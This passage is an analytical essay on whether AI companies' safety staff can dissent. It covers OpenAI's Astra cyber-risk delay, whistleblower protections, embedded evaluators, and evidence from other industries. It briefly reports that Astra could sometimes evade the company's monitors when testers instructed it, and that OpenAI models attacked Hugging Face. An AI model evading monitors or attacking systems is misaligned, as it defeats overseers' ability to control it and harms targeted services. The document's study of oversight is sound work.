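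The response to Astra was much faster. OpenAI's staff ran the tests over a few days and concluded on the night of August 6 that they could not rule out a Critical rating. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. An official told Axios that OpenAI had also voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

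In the post confirming the two-week pause in training, OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought great cost and delays to its research, and that safety and alignment projects would be the first to move to the new secure systems. Monitoring now takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. The promise to Superalignment was also 20%, but of the company's whole supply of computing power rather than of what certain models use to run. Still, OpenAI was spending heavily on safety in 2026, after refusing its safety researchers chips in 2024.

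OpenAI had divided the Preparedness work only about a week before the Astra finding, which is too short a time to tell whether the new arrangement helps or hurts. Although the failure happened before the merger and the pause after it, the people who ran the tests were probably much the same, and they were applying thresholds that the earlier teams had written.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement, on September 3, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Nobody outside the company knows the original launch date, so the length of the delay is unclear. The safety report came out the same day. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. A team under pressure to make the product look good would have been tempted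 to leave these findings out of the report. California's frontier AI law now requires companies to publish such reports, which may explain the timing better than any change in OpenAI's attitude. However, the law leaves companies much freedom in how frankly they write them.

A company can also weaken a safety commitment without reorganizing or dissolving a team. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios. The company said a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on.

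One of OpenAI's new rules could eventually provide evidence of how much authority its safety staff have. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, apparently without asking an executive first. A log of how often they paused work, who objected and how quickly the work resumed would be better evidence of their independence than another list of departures.

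## Resignations, open disagreement and legal protection

Outsiders may never see such a log, but they can see which employees criticize their company in public and, sometimes, what happens to them afterwards. Some have lost money or a job. Others seem to have lost nothing, and one critic's former chief executive agreed with him.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, shortly after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments don't oversee them effectively. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, let them raise concerns only with the companies that may be ignoring the problem. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

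1. Let people criticize the company over risks, and don't take away vested equity from those who do.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Let employees raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

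The signatories accepted that once a good anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at a frontier company, and he was still leading a research team there more than a year later. His case is mildly reassuring, although most of the anger at the time was about OpenAI, not his employer. Among the named signatories who had already left their companies, Daniel Kokotajlo had taken the greatest known financial risk. He expected to lose vested equity worth nearly $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

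OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported that the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its board's Safety and Security Committee. Neither was quite what the signatories had asked for, because both keep complaints inside the company.

### Who decides what to publish

The main objection to the letter is that one employee should not decide alone what to disclose. Suppose 20 employees know about a security flaw, and publishing it would do more harm than good because attackers could use it. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must know. If they judge independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them publishes. A harmful disclosure is therefore likely even though each employee is usually right, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

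If the employees first had to convince an independent reviewer who also had a 5% chance of being wrong, the risk would fall to about 3%. Meeting the letter's second demand would create such a reviewer. The objection therefore applies mostly to the interim period, when employees could go straight to the public. Companies could end that period by setting up the review process.

Colleagues may also stop confiding in safety staff. A product manager who thinks anyone on the safety team might publish what they hear has a reason to leave the whole team out of sensitive meetings. The team would then learn less, even if none of its members ever published anything.

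Saunders, one of the signatories, tried to narrow the disagreement in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. A trade secret helps a competitor copy a system. Confidential information also includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. Revealing that executives skipped a test, for example, wouldn't help anybody build the model. But the distinction doesn't settle every case, since the details of a security flaw may have no commercial value and still be very useful to a thief.

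### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He accused them of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and said he was leaving the industry. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on safety. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

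Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there have to stay six months before any equity vests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, and criticizing Anthropic might conceivably have raised its value, but he criticized OpenAI just as harshly. Giving up equity he could have had by waiting two months makes his sincerity more believable, but it doesn't make his claims more likely to be right.

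He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that people under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that commercial pressure had already damaged Anthropic's safety work, though as a newcomer in pretraining he might not have known if it had.

Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Exaggerated fear of competitors is one way that concern about safety can turn into commercial commitment. He also wrote, in posts quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), that executives "express fear privately" but choose their words for the press to sound sensible. If that's true, even the people at the top soften their warnings in public.

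### Agreement from Hubinger and Amodei

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and two members of OpenAI's safety staff posted that the companies should slow down, according to paddo.

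Hubinger stayed in his post. A company that required public optimism from its safety staff would hardly have tolerated his reply, so this is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about loyalty. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its leaders often talk about catastrophe, so saying that AI might kill everyone is closer to conforming there than it would be at most companies. Anthropic's tolerance for dissent would be tested more if Hubinger publicly asked it to hold back a particular model that was ready to sell.

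Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." A day earlier, he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's models had just attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement.

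Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo therefore argues that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

That is too harsh. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, though Amodei might have invited them even if Coxon had not resigned. Amodei also explained that he rejects a pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. An executive who honestly disagreed about the risk would probably give reasons like these. But Amodei's company profits from continuing, so outsiders have to judge the reasons on their merits.

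### A petition that executives signed

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several AI companies published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but does not ask any company to slow down now. The petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day, July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and later reached 1,171. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394, about a third of the total.

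Amodei signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The companies' official accounts also welcomed it. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with the company's head of research, so the list would not have helped anyone identify disloyal employees. The 2023 letter demanding Altman's return was different because employees who didn't sign it stood out.

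Meta offers a better test because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the petition on the day it appeared. He argued that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the petition, as the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported. So had Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. They may not have known Zuckerberg's view when they signed, though, and a chief scientist is hard to replace. The number of junior safety staff at Meta who signed after Zuckerberg spoke would be more informative.

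### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and oversaw twelve of the safety reports the company publishes with its launches. He resigned in early October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought was no longer good enough. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

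Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hardworking people who try to make good choices, but he thought OpenAI was not taking enough care as it sprinted "from one launch to the next". He later told NPR that its culture was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI responded that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

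His resignation is more relevant to loyalty than Coxon's, because he had a safety job and had helped with twelve launches. If such work earns idiosyncrasy credit, he should have had plenty. He may have used it on objections that executives rejected, or on smaller changes that they accepted. He may also have waited too long to object, as Thomson would predict. Knowing what he asked for before each launch would help to distinguish these possibilities.

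Constantin reports that, in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This counts against the claim that OpenAI always puts launches first. Robinson could reply that a company with enough layers of protection would have caught the problem earlier, and that this was a single decision, made two months after a public scandal.

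Robinson probably decided to leave OpenAI before it fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. He left just after the firings, but a magazine essay like his usually takes weeks to write and edit. He could publish it partly because OpenAI had dropped its old exit terms, so a resignation there is now a better warning than it was in early 2024.

### Is the pressure weak, or is speaking safer in a crowd?

Resignations with similar messages have received very different amounts of attention. By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, while Jan Leike's 2024 announcement had 6 million and that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said, and cites the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the episode as a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding the same opinion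 reveal it one after another because each sees that others already have.

Suppose ten safety researchers are equally worried but differ in how many colleagues must speak out before they will. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second researcher becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two colleagues, only the first speaks, and outsiders conclude that the other nine are content.

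The number of public dissenters is therefore a poor measure of private worry and of how strongly people feel pressed to hide it. A burst of dissent can follow a small change, such as a colleague's resignation or a chief executive's essay, and silence is just as hard to interpret. In this example, nine of the ten researchers were under the same pressure in both cases.

Senior people's views probably matter more than numbers. By September 2026, Pachocki and Chen had signed the petition, and Pachocki had answered Coxon by calling for "extreme caution", so employees who said AI was dangerous were no longer disagreeing with their bosses. The four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously in 2024 were asking their employer to accept limits on its control over them, and no executive joined them. The difference in openness may come more from what people asked for than from any change in how OpenAI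 treats dissent.

The public record shows that safety staff don't always have to sound optimistic. It offers much less evidence on whether they can oppose a specific launch, say that a named executive ignored a warning, or testify to outsiders. Those acts are closer to the purpose of an internal risk function, and they would harm a company more. Having popular ideas doesn't protect someone from being fired, either. OpenAI fired Wang two months after its own research chief signed a petition built on her term "pacing", though the company says it did so for unrelated reasons.

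Researchers could also use the petition to study how dissent affects careers, by following safety staff at each company for two years and comparing signers with similar colleagues who did not sign. They would need to count promotions, transfers and invitations to launch reviews as well as dismissals. If signers do worse at Meta but not at OpenAI or Anthropic, that would suggest dissent is safe mainly where executives agree with it.

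### What the law protects

The Right to Warn signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025) made the same point in Lawfare. Legislators have since closed part of this gap, but the protections differ in whom they cover and which reports they protect.

| Protection | Whom it covers | Which disclosures | Does it reach quiet penalties? |
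|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the act, to officials or to certain people inside the company | Probably, if they seriously harm a career |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Reports of AI-related lawbreaking, security lapses or serious public danger, to federal officials or inside the company | Yes, if they change the terms of employment |
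| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Reports of breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Yes, explicitly |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | OpenAI staff | Concerns raised inside the company or with government agencies | On paper, but OpenAI investigates itself |
| Access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | What they see, and what approved staff tell them | No |

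California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The section covers reports of such a danger even if nobody has broken a law.

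The act was apparently written for people like the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. It probably would not cover Coxon, because he worked on pretraining and raised his concerns on X. It also would not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, because its list of permitted recipients includes no private evaluators. Older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their managers, but it helps little when the dangerous conduct is legal.

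SB 53 deals fairly well with cases where a company had mixed motives for punishing an employee. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that had been looking for an excuse would not automatically escape liability by pointing to a real but minor breach of the rules. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform directors and officers every quarter. These requirements meet part of the letter's second demand.

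The act forbids retaliation but doesn't list its forms. In discrimination law, a related field, California's courts have counted actions that materially harm someone's job or chances of promotion, but not minor slights. A demotion would therefore qualify. Leaving an employee out of a launch meeting probably would not, unless it happened so often that she could no longer do her job. A move like Mądry's, which leaders described as a bigger role, would be very hard to challenge even if they had meant it as a punishment.

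Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it does not appear to have become law by December 2026. It would protect staff nationwide, including contractors and people who don't work on safety, if they report a substantial and specific danger or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take those rights away. For now, federal protection comes mostly from laws written for other purposes, such as securities fraud laws, which would help someone who reported that a company had misled investors about safety. Securities fraud laws will matter more if OpenAI and Anthropic go public, which Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described them as preparing to do.

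Lawmakers also have to decide how serious a danger must be before the law protects people who disclose it. In comments on a policy report, LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended explicitly protecting people who disclose serious risks even when the developer has broken no law. It advised against making a breach of company policy a condition of protection, because a company could then reduce its employees' protection by writing weaker policies.

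### European rules and company policies

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It lists many forms of retaliation that American laws leave judges to identify, including transfers, withheld promotions, bad performance reviews and ostracism. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected. The directive also protects disclosure to the public in some cases, such as when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. This protection is close to the Right to Warn letter's fourth demand, but it covers only suspected breaches of EU law.

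The main weakness of EU whistleblower protection is its reach, because it works through the national laws of EU countries and most staff of frontier companies work in California or London. A researcher in San Francisco who told European regulators about a breach of the AI Act could find it hard to enforce her rights against her manager. Google DeepMind's London staff are covered by British law, which forbids any "detriment" to workers for reporting what they reasonably believe is a likely danger to someone's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

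The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes further than the directive in one respect. The code lists not punishing people who inform the authorities about serious risks as a sign of a healthy risk culture, and it counts negative evaluations and a hostile workplace as punishment. It also mentions anonymous surveys of whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Such surveys could detect a chilling effect that complaints would not reveal, but they would still miss a selection effect.

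Company policies can be broader than most statutes because they can cover every employee and dangers that break no law. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. These policies are hard to enforce because an employee must rely on the company she is complaining about to investigate. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's October dismissals exposed the danger of such self-policing.

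Laws that mainly punish dismissal may also change how companies retaliate. If firing a critic could lead to a lawsuit, her manager has more reason to give her dull projects and wait for her to resign. The law still helps her if she keeps her salary and can go on objecting, but it does little for oversight if she no longer sees the test results.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, the day of Amodei's first essay, Altman matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". This could make oversight less dependent on employees taking risks, because evaluators who can read the logs themselves don't need staff to describe them. A few days later, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the evaluators' work, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full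 access* (2026).

The program OpenAI introduced in November was narrower than Altman had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, said it could talk freely only to employees OpenAI had approved in advance. Its assessors had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approached them. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

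OpenAI replied that no standards for such programs existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. Under its plan, assessors get a secure place to work on site and can publish, subject to a disclosure period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners but thinks the program does not meet Altman's pledge. Caution about Slack is understandable because the messages contain trade secrets and private conversations, and staff might write less frankly if outsiders could read everything.

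The approval rule is harder to defend. An employee who isn't on the list and wants to report a problem has to let OpenAI know that she is talking, which a frightened employee would avoid. The people on the list may also be the ones executives trust most, so even if they all answer honestly, the assessors could hear a more reassuring view than the whole staff would give.

Legislation could set a minimum standard. Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI. They include embedded evaluators but not whistleblower protection, even though evaluators need candid employees who, as Von Arx put it, "tell you what you're missing."

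Random interviews would solve much of the problem without letting outsiders read every message. Suppose an assessor interviews 40 employees chosen at random and later asks OpenAI about a gap in its monitoring. Executives would know only that one of the 40 might have mentioned it. Under the current rule, if only one unapproved employee had asked to talk that month, executives would have a very good idea who had mentioned the gap.

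## Measured effects of loyalty pressure in other industries

There are only about half a dozen frontier AI companies, too few to study statistically how loyalty affects oversight. Brokerages, banks, large public companies and an aircraft manufacturer also pay people to deliver unwelcome judgments, and researchers have collected years of data on them. The researchers usually measured proxies for loyalty, such as optimism about a client, owing one's job to the chief executive, or fear of a bad review.

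### Stock analysts who were optimistic

A stock analyst at a brokerage forecasts companies' earnings, supposedly to inform investors. But the brokerage earns commissions when investors buy shares, and fees when it underwrites a company's new shares (sells them to investors for the company). High forecasts help with both. The analyst is in a similar position to a safety evaluator whose employer wants to launch.

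Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves between employers. They counted the ten or so most prestigious brokerages each year as high status, and treated a move into that group as a promotion and a move out of it as a demotion. They scored each analyst on two things, averaged over three years:

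1. For accuracy, they ranked everyone who covered the same company by the size of their error, so that nobody lost points for covering companies that are hard to predict.
2. For optimism, they took the share of an analyst's forecasts that were above the average of the other analysts' forecasts for the same company.

The least accurate tenth of analysts were 62% more likely than others to move down to a lesser brokerage, and the most accurate tenth were 41% more likely to move up from one. But after accounting for accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. Only about 2.7% of analysts at lesser brokerages moved up each year, so a 90% increase would bring that to roughly 5.2%.

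The most pessimistic tenth did slightly worse than others, but chance could easily explain the difference. Brokerages apparently rewarded optimists but did little to punish pessimists. This selection effect would gradually fill the top brokerages with optimists, but it wouldn't show up in a list of dismissals.

Optimism seemed to matter more to an analyst's career, and accuracy less, when the analyst's employer had underwritten the shares, though the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s. A very poor accuracy record raised an analyst's yearly risk of demotion by 8.1 percentage points before 1996, but by only 4.6 points afterwards. AI companies have a lot of money at stake in each launch and are in a boom of their own, so the later period is probably a better guide to them than the earlier one.

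Star analysts, whom money managers vote the best in each industry every year, had some protection. A very poor record raised their risk of demotion by only 1.6 points, compared with 5.2 points for other analysts. This looks like idiosyncrasy credit, except that stars were excused for being wrong rather than for dissenting.

The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned analysts to be optimistic, so the optimists may have been better at something else that brokerages value, such as winning over clients. Hong and Kubik suggest that writing a convincing optimistic report takes some skill. Ke and Yu (2006) propose instead that analysts bias their forecasts to please the managers of the companies they cover and so get better access to private information. They found the same pattern whether or not the brokerage had an investment banking business. If they are right, the analysts' own bosses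 may not have wanted optimism. This explanation fits an AI company's outside assessors better than its safety staff, because assessors such as METR and Apollo Research can only evaluate what the company lets them see.

Hong and Kubik also looked at careers within a brokerage, where managers decide which analysts cover important companies such as Microsoft. Inaccurate analysts were over 20% more likely than others to lose these assignments. Optimistic analysts were more likely to keep theirs, but the effect was smaller and too imprecise to rely on. Optimism clearly helped analysts only when they moved between employers, so the study is weaker evidence about a safety lead who hopes to rise within one company.

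### Internal auditors on their way to management

Internal auditors check their own company's accounts and procedures. At many companies, people hold the job for a time before moving into management. *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites a report that most Fortune 500 companies systematically move internal auditors into operating jobs. An auditor at one of these companies may be checking a department where she will work next year.

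Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of board audit committees about rotating internal auditors, then tested what they had learned on company data. Companies that rotated their auditors had worse financial reporting than companies that didn't. They also found that the harm was smaller when companies kept the same head of audit or the same supervisors, when the board's audit committee provided oversight, or when management provided oversight and direction.

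The last safeguard is puzzling if auditors wanted to please management, because closer supervision by management should then have made the problem worse. Rotating auditors are also inexperienced and leave just as they become good at the job, so some of the harm would probably occur even if no auditor cared about her next boss. Companies also choose whether to rotate their auditors, and those that treat audit as a training ground may already have cared less about their accounts.

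Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, model the quality of an audit team as competence and independence acting together. Suppose an auditor finds 90% of the serious errors and reports half of those, so the board hears about 45%. The board would hear about 50% if she found every error but still reported only half, and about 90% if she instead reported everything she now finds. An AI company whose evaluators were as skilled and as guarded as this auditor would gain far more by protecting them than by hiring better ones.

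Auditor rotation closely resembles the quick turnover of OpenAI's heads of Preparedness, who all moved on to other jobs in the company. FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence* reports the Institute of Internal Auditors' advice for cases where a head of audit comes from the finance department and may return to work for the chief financial officer. The audit committee should help choose and evaluate her, and should look especially hard at audits of the finance department. If possible, she should report to someone outside that department. OpenAI could adapt this by giving the board's Safety and Security Committee a say in who leads safety and what job that person gets next.

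### Executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive

Chief executives who help choose the other executives tend to get people who share their outlook and feel some gratitude. This might encourage fraud, because colleagues go along with it or keep quiet, or prevent it, because people who know each other well notice trouble early and can speak frankly. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, set out both possibilities and tested them on 2,736 American companies between 1996 and 2006. For each company, they counted how many of the four top executives below the chief executive, and how many of the directors, had taken their posts during that chief executive's tenure.

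Long (2015) reports in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)* that when all four executives had arrived under the current chief executive, fraud was 20% more likely to occur and 12% less likely to come to light than when none had. When all the directors had arrived under the chief executive, fraud was 19% more likely to occur and 14% less likely to come to light. Khanna and colleagues accounted for how long the chief executive had been in office, since those who stay longer naturally appoint more colleagues.

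Undiscovered fraud does not appear in any database, so the three researchers estimated it from 309 known cases. They used a statistical model with one part for committing fraud and another for getting caught. Suppose that companies with no such appointees commit 100 frauds and half of them come to light. An equal number of companies whose top executives are all appointees would commit 120, of which 44% would come to light. The number of known frauds would rise only from 50 to 53, while the number of hidden frauds would rise from 50 to 67. The method's weakness is that its results depend on assumptions about frauds that nobody has seen.

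Chief executives who plan to commit fraud may also appoint colleagues who won't object, so the fraud may partly explain the appointments. To address this, Khanna and colleagues used vacancies created by the deaths of executives and directors, which were outside the chief executive's control, and the link between appointments and fraud held. Sharing a school, a former employer or a club with the chief executive had no clear effect on fraud. The researchers suggest that people feel more loyal to someone who gave them a job than to someone with a similar background.

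The same kind of gratitude could arise in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members owe their seats to the person they advise. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (2014), an earlier summary by the same researchers, reports that of the usual checks on management, only an independent audit committee helped offset the effect. This supports keeping executives off the board committee that oversees safety, as OpenAI has done since September 2024. But the research concerns fraud, which is deliberate, and an executive who launches a dangerous model usually believes it is safe enough. Grateful colleagues may also be less likely to correct an honest mistake, but this study doesn't test that.

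### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks employ risk managers partly to stop traders from making bets that pay a little in most years and occasionally lose a fortune. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with more powerful risk managers had come through the financial crisis better. They studied 72 listed American banking groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets, and built an index of the strength of risk management from six facts about each:

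- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether the risk officer was an executive officer of the bank;
- whether the risk officer was among its five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so having one can't explain why some banks did so much worse than others in the crisis. Every frontier AI company likewise employs people to work on safety, but their presence is weak evidence of how much power they have.

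The risk officer's standing did predict results. Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's *tail risk* as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. It averaged 4.7%. A bank whose index had been one standard deviation higher before the crisis, a fairly large difference, had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. It also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over 1995 to 2010 as a whole, the same difference in the index went with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would shrink the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

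A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, which would make the officer seem responsible for the effects of the bank's caution. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did, so some banks may have a risky culture that persists even after a crisis. But the largest estimate, the 13% reduction, comes from comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in culture. Ellul and Yerramilli believed that a changing appetite for risk explained some of the effect, but concluded from further tests that it could not explain all of it. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a review of this research, also notes how hard it is to establish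 causation.

Banks with strong risk management seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but most of the difference disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks having bought far more of them.

The index gives higher scores for rank and pay rather than for distance from the business. A risk officer who scores well is a senior insider whom the chief executive has to take seriously. This supports Hollander's view that standing matters, and gives reason to doubt that safety staff should keep apart from the rest of the company. But the index does not measure how the risk officer gained that standing, and a bank can grant high rank without first asking for a show of loyalty. The index also leaves out shares and options when comparing the risk officer's pay with the chief executive's, so it is not evidence that a large stake in the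 company improves oversight.

The reporting line seems to matter as well. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 American banks and found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis. Together, the two studies support having a risk officer with an executive's rank who answers to the board. OpenAI's head of safety instead reports to a vice president in the research organization.

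In ordinary years, banks with stronger risk management had no better share returns than other banks. Their returns were higher only in 2007 and 2008, so an executive who watched the share price would have seen no benefit from a powerful risk officer until the crisis had begun.

### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do much of its checking. About 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the regulator's behalf, but Boeing decides their pay and promotions. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators later found that many of these employees felt pressured to keep projects moving and saw no clear way to reach a sympathetic person at the FAA.

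Boeing surveyed its certification staff in 2019, and in 2022 it hired an outside firm, Integrity Lab, to survey them again. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* gives the results:

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Had encountered interference, or thought they had | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| Worried about retaliation | 37.1% | 24.1% |
| Response rate | 60% | 71% |

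Reported interference fell by about two-thirds, but fear of retaliation fell by only about a third. If the surveys are comparable, much of the fear persisted after the conduct that caused it had declined, as one would expect of a chilling effect. If an AI company stopped all retaliation, its safety staff might therefore take years to believe it.

But the surveys may not be comparable. A different organization ran the second one, with new questions it worked on with the FAA. The 2022 survey also seems to have recorded where people worked and what they did, which might have made frightened employees less candid. There was also no comparison group. Between the surveys, Congress passed a new law, the FAA gave every member of the certification staff a named contact at the agency, and Boeing reorganized, so it is impossible to say which change helped.

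The 2020 law also required a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Boeing had separated the administration of its certification work from the design engineers, and the panel agreed that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some staff told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers' behavior changed or they received new assignments they hadn't asked for.

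The reorganization was also incomplete in practice. Some certification engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Managers who decided pay and promotion could also be responsible for investigating safety reports from their own staff. Boeing had an anonymous reporting system, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to raise concerns with their managers. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of the executives' annual bonus for 2022.

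The panel heard of cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's own oversight team and the Boeing certification staff who acted for the FAA, without consulting either group.

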